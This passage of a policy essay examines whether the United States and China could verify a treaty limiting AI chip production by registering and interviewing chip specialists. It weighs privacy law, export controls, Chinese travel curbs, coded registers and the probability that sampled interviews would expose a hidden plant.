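Inspectors with a right to choose whom they interview need to know who works in the field. The inspectors also give up some privacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to send every member the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors, along with their qualifications and experience. But inspectors know this when they take the job, whereas an engineer who joined a chip company ten years ago did not agree to have her name given to a rival government.

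#### Privacy under American law

The Supreme Court has never firmly decided whether the Constitution protects personal information from the government. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract workers at a space laboratory in California objected to background checks that asked about drug treatment and sent open-ended questions to their references. The Court assumed that some right to privacy existed but ruled against them. It found the questions reasonable for an employer and noted that the Privacy Act limited what the government could do with the answers.

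The decision supports compiling a list much better than it supports handing that list to China. The Court was reassured because the workers' information would mostly stay inside the government, whereas a personnel declaration is meant to be shared outside it. But a name, an employer and a speciality are less intimate than a history of drug treatment, and many engineers publish all three online. Congress could probably authorise the disclosure if it limited who could see the list and how they could use it.

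The 1998 Act excludes personnel and research data from chemical inspections unless the Convention requires that data, so a chip treaty with a similar statute would need to require staff declarations explicitly.

#### Dutch specialists

The most advanced chips are made with machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose engineers work at customers' plants in many countries. A list of the people who can keep those machines running would include Dutch citizens, even if the Netherlands had not joined the treaty.

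European data protection law lets ASML send its employees' names outside the European Union only on certain legal grounds, and a demand from a foreign authority is not enough by itself. The EU has not recognised China as protecting personal data adequately. Its arrangement with the United States covers companies that sign up to it but not federal agencies. The Netherlands could allow such transfers through a binding agreement that included safeguards and gave engineers a way to complain. Courts might still object, as the European Court of Justice did in 2017 when it blocked a draft agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada until negotiators improved its protections. The court accepted such transfers in principle.

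The law does not apply to activities that fall outside EU law, such as a member state's national security, so the Dutch government might argue that it could supply the list itself. European law would also usually not apply to an American plant that handed over its own record of visiting engineers, so a Dutch technician could end up on the list without anyone in the Netherlands having sent her name.

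#### Recruitment, sanctions and violence

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The United States ratified it in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A state could defend a list of weapons specialists as lawful if a statute authorised it, and as reasonable if the arms control treaty could not work without it. This defence weakens as the danger to the people on the list grows. European human rights law goes further and requires a government to take reasonable steps to protect someone when it knows of a real and immediate threat to their life.

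For most chip specialists, the most likely consequence of being listed would be a job offer. A complete list sorted by speciality would save a rival's recruiters much work and help an intelligence service find people with debts or relatives abroad. A government could also use the list to impose sanctions or refuse visas. Killing is much less likely between two nuclear powers at peace, but a government might not want to rely on that, because Iranian scientists have been murdered, including at least one who was on a public UN list.

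Specialists' names can be kept confidential only if the computers that store them are secure. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. Three years later the Netherlands announced that it had expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack the OPCW.

Replacing names with codes would give specialists limited protection if the list also described their work. Suppose a list of 4,000 specialists sorts them by 20 employers, 25 specialities and ten bands of experience. There are 5,000 possible combinations, so many people would be the only one with theirs. Anyone with access to patents and conference programmes could start to work out their names. A list that gave only each person's employer and a random number would be much safer. Inspectors could use it to choose people at random,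 but not to find the person who knows about a particular machine.

### The same request in Arizona and Shanghai

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty that limits the production of advanced chips, and inspectors suspect that a plant made more in March than it declared. They ask to meet a production engineer at her workplace, with an official from her government in the room. They want to know how many wafers the line finished in March and what she changed to get it running again after a breakdown. Two engineers get this request, Dana in Arizona and Lin in Shanghai.

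If Congress has not passed a law to carry out the treaty, Dana can decline. Her employer may press her to attend, because the Constitution restrains the government and not private companies. But a court might object if officials had told the company to threaten her job. If she goes, she can answer the first question once her employer agrees to release the figure. Answering the second could be a crime, because the inspector is Chinese and her company has no export licence for the conversation.

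With the right statute, the Commerce Department can summon the specialist and license both answers. She can hire a lawyer and ask a judge to throw out the summons, which might take months. If she fears prosecution, she can refuse to answer until she gets immunity. Once she has immunity, a judge can jail her for contempt if she stays silent, and prosecutors can charge her with perjury if she lies.

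Lin would probably be interviewed much sooner. Once the authorities have approved the interview, her employer will tell her to go, and she is unlikely to find a court that would stop it. Chinese criminal procedure forbids forcing people to prove their own guilt, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators truthfully, and neither rule was written for interviews by foreign inspectors. She will have the permitted answers ready, which may include the number of wafers but not the repair. If state security officers later investigate whether she gave away secrets, the Counter-Espionage Law obliges her to tell them truthfully what she knows.

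Under current law, Washington could not compel Dana to speak. Congress could change that by requiring Dana to answer, subject to immunity, although no court seems to have decided whether it may do so for a foreign government's inspectors. Beijing could compel attendance but not candour. Candour would be hard to enforce in Arizona too, because a perjury charge requires proof that Dana lied, and "I don't remember" is hard to disprove.

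Both women also face heavier penalties for saying too much than for saying too little, so an engineer in either country has good reason to keep her answers short. Dana risks up to 20 years in prison for a wilful export violation and up to five for perjury. Lin risks life in prison for illegally disclosing a secret, and it is not clear that misleading a foreign inspector would be a crime.

In practice, the interviews would fail in different ways in the two countries. In Arizona, the inspectors might wait months for a judge and then meet a witness whose lawyer objects to many of their questions. In Shanghai, they might get a prompt meeting and a rehearsed account. Each government could then accuse the other of bad faith, even if the clause bound them equally and both had followed their own laws.

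A signed permission that listed the subjects each engineer could discuss, and protected her from prosecution for discussing them, would help with both problems. Britain, Russia and the United States included part of this in their 1993 rules for laboratory visits, which required the host to ensure that staff had permission to talk about past work. Dana could stop worrying about the export rules, and Lin could show the permission to the security officers.

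## Could the United States and China open their chip specialists to each other?

The interviews in Arizona and Shanghai assumed a treaty that does not exist. The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but neither has publicly proposed a joint limit on AI chips. If they agreed to one, each would want to know that the other had no secret chip factory. The most likely witnesses would be people who had worked in such a factory, or whose colleagues had left to work there.

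### Why a chip treaty would need people

An advanced chip plant usually costs more than $10 billion, takes years to build and uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites would probably spot a full-sized one. A small production line would be easier to hide inside an existing industrial site. If it processed 1,000 silicon wafers a month, with 60 large AI processors on each wafer and half of them usable, it would still produce 360,000 working processors a year.

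A secret line also needs experienced staff. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, delayed the opening of its first plant in Arizona by a year. TSMC had the machines and the money, but it said too few workers had the skills to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. A government building a plant in secret would have the same problem and could not advertise the jobs. It would have to take people from existing plants and machine makers, where colleagues would notice they had left.

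For now, inspectors could probably learn more by counting machines than by interviewing specialists. The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints them with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML sells the machines, and Dutch export controls have kept them out of China. Chinese plants can make fairly advanced chips on ASML's older machines by repeating some of the printing steps, but ASML also knows how many of those it has sold. Once China builds its own machines, ASML's sales records will no longer show how many China has, and inspectors will have to rely more on the people who build and run them.

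### How each country guards its specialists

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. The rule covers American companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. It applies even when the work involves no American product, so an American in Shanghai may need a licence to service a Japanese machine. Within days, American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

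The department narrowed the rule a year later. It exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. Those companies must still follow the export rules for their products. An American who works directly for an advanced Chinese chipmaker generally still needs a licence. Some specialists changed their nationality instead. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule appeared, but by 2025 the company listed him as Chinese.

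The rule keeps know-how out of Chinese plants, but it also removed people who could have described what those plants were doing. If the two countries ever signed a treaty, American inspectors would start out knowing less about the plants than they might have in 2021.

China restricts its specialists' foreign travel. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Beijing had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and the leaders of state-owned companies. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September, the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens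 travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to bar people from leaving if they consider them a danger to industrial or technological security, AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

Resolution 1441 let inspectors take Iraqi scientists abroad with their families. Taking some Chinese specialists abroad under a treaty would now require Beijing's permission for their families as well as for them. The travel curbs also show that Beijing already keeps a list of some of its most important specialists, so China would not have to start a personnel declaration from scratch. Bloomberg reports that Beijing plans to add names to the list over time.

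#### Poaching and spying

Both governments have reasons for their caution. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of using the company's plant designs to plan a copy in Xi'an, China, near Samsung's own factory. He denied it. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in a US court to trade-secret theft involving memory technology from the American company Micron, but in 2024 a judge acquitted UMC's Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, because prosecutors had not proved their case. Even with company records and years of investigation, courts can struggle to determine who took what, and inspectors would usually have less evidence.

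American suspicion has also harmed innocent people. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against scientists collapsed and critics accused it of singling out people of Chinese origin. An American engineer born in China might reasonably worry about how a private meeting with Chinese inspectors would look to the FBI. An engineer in China has more to fear. In March 2025 China's Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former research engineer to death for selling secrets to foreign spies.

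The political climate has since worsened. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip designer Nvidia after a newspaper reported his affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. Whatever the truth, few chip executives will now want to meet Chinese officials in private.

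#### A project with false names

*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes a secret Chinese lithography project. According to its unnamed sources, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. One engineer received an identity card with a false name when he joined, and he recognised former ASML colleagues there who were also using false names.

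China has no treaty duty to disclose such a project, so the secrecy is not evidence of cheating. But inspectors could face the same kind of concealment. A list of staff under their working names would match the identity cards at the gate without revealing who these people were. The disguise is imperfect, because ASML still knows whom it used to employ.

### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

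Chinese and American officials held trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, just before President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump at the White House. They agreed on an AI dialogue led by the same two officials who run the trade talks, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent. China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during the September talks as the first session, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the American administration put the first session in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

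ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government wrote about AI. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage mentions verification, chip production or access to specialists, nor does the brief announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

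On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help each government examine its own companies' models, but it would not let either check the other's. He has also suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Each government can work against those dangers without letting the other into its laboratories.

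Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear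 whether the promised November session took place.

The two countries are still competing openly over chips. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents held hands and hugged while these disputes continued. Back in Washington, Trump said that "Whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States led in AI, with China second.

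Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological lead. The same article calls nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Beijing could object to a chip treaty on the same grounds, because equal limits would favor the country with more chips and equal inspections would reveal how far behind China is.

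### What the AI-treaty proposals ask of people

Researchers have gone further than the governments, although most of their proposals concern how countries use AI chips rather than how they make them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three rely on technology, such as security features in the chips or devices that intercept the data passing between them. The other three are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

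Interviews could start early, while much of the technology still needs research. Baker and colleagues also expect them to help with every part of the task, including the search for hidden data centres. But they are unsure how effective interviews would be, since that depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie undetected. They add that better lie detectors might help, but that governments could abuse them.

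*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and research towards AI far more capable than people. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors provide. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the small secret production line imagined earlier would exceed the limit in its first morning.

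The draft uses interviews and whistleblowers mainly to enforce the research ban. It relies on intelligence, supply-chain records, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and it tracks new chips through the few companies that make them. This is sensible while production remains so concentrated, but it would work less well if a country secretly built its own supply chain. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also extends verification to chip production, and it suggests neutral places for interviews, which could be used for chip engineers as well as AI researchers.

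Scher and colleagues admit that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages. A government could apply the same approach to its specialists, starting with offers that reveal little about them.

### A ladder of offers

Each row below assumes both countries make the same offer. The gains, losses and objections are inferences from the record and the two countries' current policies.

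| Offer | Side | Gain | Loss | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcounts | United States | Sees large shifts in Chinese staffing | Shows which of its plants are short of skills | China could invent the totals |
| | China | Sees the same at American plants | Shows which technologies it is pushing hardest | The figures would guide American sanctions |
| Coded registers | United States | Can follow moves between plants and draw random samples | Helps China work out who its key engineers are | Companies would be reporting their staff to a rival |
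| | China | Gets the same view of American plants | Transfers could point to priority projects | Washington would use the register for sanctions and recruitment |
| Supervised interviews at declared plants | United States | Can compare answers with production records | May reveal manufacturing know-how | Chinese witnesses would recite prepared answers |
| | China | Meets engineers whom American export rules now largely close off | May reveal suppliers and weaknesses | Inspectors would be spying for the Commerce Department |
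| Neutral interviewers | United States | Gets answers without sending Chinese officials into its plants | Has to trust someone else's judgement | Neutral staff could leak or miss a lie |
| | China | Gets answers without admitting American officials | The same | Most of the qualified foreigners come from American partners |
| Private interviews | United States | Best chance of hearing about a hidden project | Cannot stop its engineers from revealing too much | China would question its own people afterwards |
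| | China | Can question Americans without a government minder | Risks leaks and defections | Foreigners would be interrogating its citizens |

Headcounts are easy to report, and the annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention already provide a model. If a plant reported 400 lithography engineers one year and 320 the next, with no fall in output, the other side could ask where the 80 had gone. But a government that had diverted 80 experienced engineers could hide this by hiring 80 graduates and reporting the same total.

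A coded register would make that trick harder, because it would show each person's experience. Inspectors could also test the register by taking, say, 60 names from old conference programmes, patents or ASML's records of former staff and asking to see the matching entries. Suppose a country has 2,100 specialists and leaves 100 off the register. If those 100 are as likely as the others to appear in these sources, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the 60 names would include at least one of them.

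A missing entry doesn't prove cheating, since the person may have retired, died or changed careers. But it gives inspectors a specific question to ask without relying on anyone accidentally revealing something. The two sides could also protect most of the names by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find out which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

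The test would miss people who have left few public traces. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen project also employed about 100 recent graduates to take apart and copy components. Many of them would not appear in any patent or company record abroad. The test would work better on the experienced engineers, who are harder to replace.

#### Asking where people worked

An inspector looking for a secret chip plant needs to know where people have been working, not how to etch a chip. She could ask an engineer which sites he has visited in the past year, whether anyone has offered him a job he could not discuss, and what happened to colleagues who left. He could usually answer without revealing manufacturing know-how.

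Questions about where and when a specialist worked would largely avoid the American rules on deemed exports. An answer could still reveal a Chinese state secret if it named a classified site, but inspectors would learn something from a refusal to answer. An official in the room would also have a clear limit to enforce, and could stop a question about gas flow or temperature while allowing one about last month's shift. A treaty that also capped production would expose more, because it is harder to ask about a declared plant's output without asking about its methods.

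Supervision would do the most harm when an engineer knows about a secret plant, since he is unlikely to mention it in front of an official. A colleague who doesn't realise that a fact is sensitive may still reveal it. She might say that several of her friends moved to Shenzhen and stopped answering messages. An official could then end the conversation, but the interviewer would already have heard the remark.

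#### Who counts as neutral?

Neutral interviewers could limit what each government learns by keeping the details to themselves and reporting only whether a person's account was consistent or needed a second look. In South Africa, one cleared engineer similarly passed on only a summary.

If experts from other countries conducted the interviews, the obvious candidates would come from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Belgium, which has a leading chip research centre. Beijing would regard most of them as American partners, and it does not consider Taiwan a foreign country. Asking people where they worked requires less expertise than asking about manufacturing, so interviews limited to work history could draw on a wider range of interviewers. A retired auditor from Singapore, for example, could notice that two colleagues gave conflicting accounts of where they had spent the spring.

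Private interviews would allow the frankest answers, but each government would worry most about the other recruiting its staff. Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors sit alone with engineers whom Chinese intelligence might like to recruit, and Beijing would have to let Americans do the same. As in Iraq, removing the minder would only partly reduce the engineers' fear of speaking openly, because their own government could question them afterwards.

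### What fifty interviews would find

Suppose a country registers 2,000 chip specialists and has secretly moved 100 of them (5 per cent) to a hidden plant, while its records still place them at their old jobs. If inspectors interview 50 people picked at random from the register, the chance that they meet at least one diverted specialist is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The true figure is slightly higher because nobody would be interviewed twice.

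An interview with a diverted specialist may not expose the secret plant. Suppose it does so one time in ten. Any given interview then has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the plant (0.05 × 0.1), and 50 interviews have about a 22 per cent chance. If a minder cuts the one-in-ten chance to one in fifty, the chance over 50 interviews falls to about 5 per cent. If the country never registered the 100 diverted specialists, the inspectors cannot select them, and the chance of exposure through them is zero.

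More interviews would help, but with a one in ten chance of exposure, inspectors would need about 460, nearly a quarter of everyone on the register, for a 90 per cent chance of success. If they instead repeated the 50 interviews every year, the chance would reach about 71 per cent over five years, provided the diverted staff did not get better at lying. A government that expected its plant to run for a decade would have to take that risk seriously.

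The calculation also leaves out the diverted specialists' former colleagues. Suppose another 500 people on the register know someone who left for an unexplained job, and one in fifty of them would mention it if interviewed. That would raise the chance of learning something from 50 interviews to about 40 per cent. Interviewing colleagues would also work when the diverted specialists were missing from the register, because the colleagues would still be on it.

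False alarms would be more common than discoveries. If one honest interview in fifty contains a suspicious contradiction, 50 interviews would produce an average of about one false alarm and 0.25 true exposures. Inspectors could not accuse a government because of a contradiction alone. They would have to check a shift record or ask to visit a building, and the treaty would need to give them the right to do so.

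### Why they might never agree

Both governments treat their specialists' knowledge as a strategic asset, and most of the measures described above are designed to keep it from the other side. Interviews would require exceptions to these controls while the two countries were still competing. Even an innocent answer could help a rival. For example, an American inspector who learned that a Chinese plant depended on one imported chemical would know what the Commerce Department should restrict next. A treaty could forbid using the information this way, but the inspector would still know it, and Beijing would struggle to prove that it had led to a new restriction.

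Each side could also believe it was losing more than the other. The United States has better manufacturing technology to protect, while China has more to hide about its suppliers and progress. Equal rights would not remove this difference and might make agreement harder, since each government would judge the deal by what it most feared revealing.

Taiwan is another obstacle. Most of the people who make the world's best AI chips work there, for TSMC, and a treaty that covered only specialists in the United States and mainland China would leave them out. Beijing would have little reason to accept that gap, but it would also object to Taiwan joining as a separate party, because it considers Taiwan part of China. Washington, for its part, cannot order Taiwanese engineers to attend interviews.

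Instead of interviewing specialists, governments can watch construction from space, count lithography machines, trace chemicals and recruit spies, all without giving the other side any rights at home. As long as these methods work well enough, an American president would have little reason to let Chinese officials question engineers in Arizona. If the methods stopped working because China had secretly built its own supply chain, the most important specialists would probably be missing from the register.

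### What could change their minds

The objections apply mainly to private interviews and lists of names, and much less to supervised questions about where people have worked. The United States and China already accept supervised interviews at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1990s the United States let Russian experts into American drug company sites in return for access in Russia, and in 2022 China let American inspectors question its auditors. Both countries have therefore accepted some foreign questioning when they wanted what they would get in return.

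The United States and China would first have to want a limit on chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI, or a near miss, could persuade rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did. A shared fear of losing control of AI could have the same effect. Each government would then weigh the danger of opening its plants against the danger of an unchecked race, rather than against the comfort of keeping its secrets. This is speculative, and a crisis could just as easily make both sides more suspicious.

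Interviews would also have to become more necessary. They probably will if China succeeds in making its own lithography machines, because foreign sales records would then be a weaker guide to what it can produce. American inspectors would have more reason to ask about people, and China might have less to fear from showing its plants once it no longer depended on imports that the United States could cut off.

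An agreement might start with headcounts at a few declared plants in each country. Supervised interviews could follow, limited to where people worked and when, with a written promise that neither government would prosecute anyone for an honest answer. Registers listing specialists by code would come later, once each side had seen how the other handled the first headcounts. Taiwan might take part without signing as a state, by having TSMC admit inspectors as a company. Private interviews would be the hardest to agree on. The two governments might accept them only when records and site visits had failed to settle a specific suspicion, and only with a neutral interviewer instead of an official from the other country.
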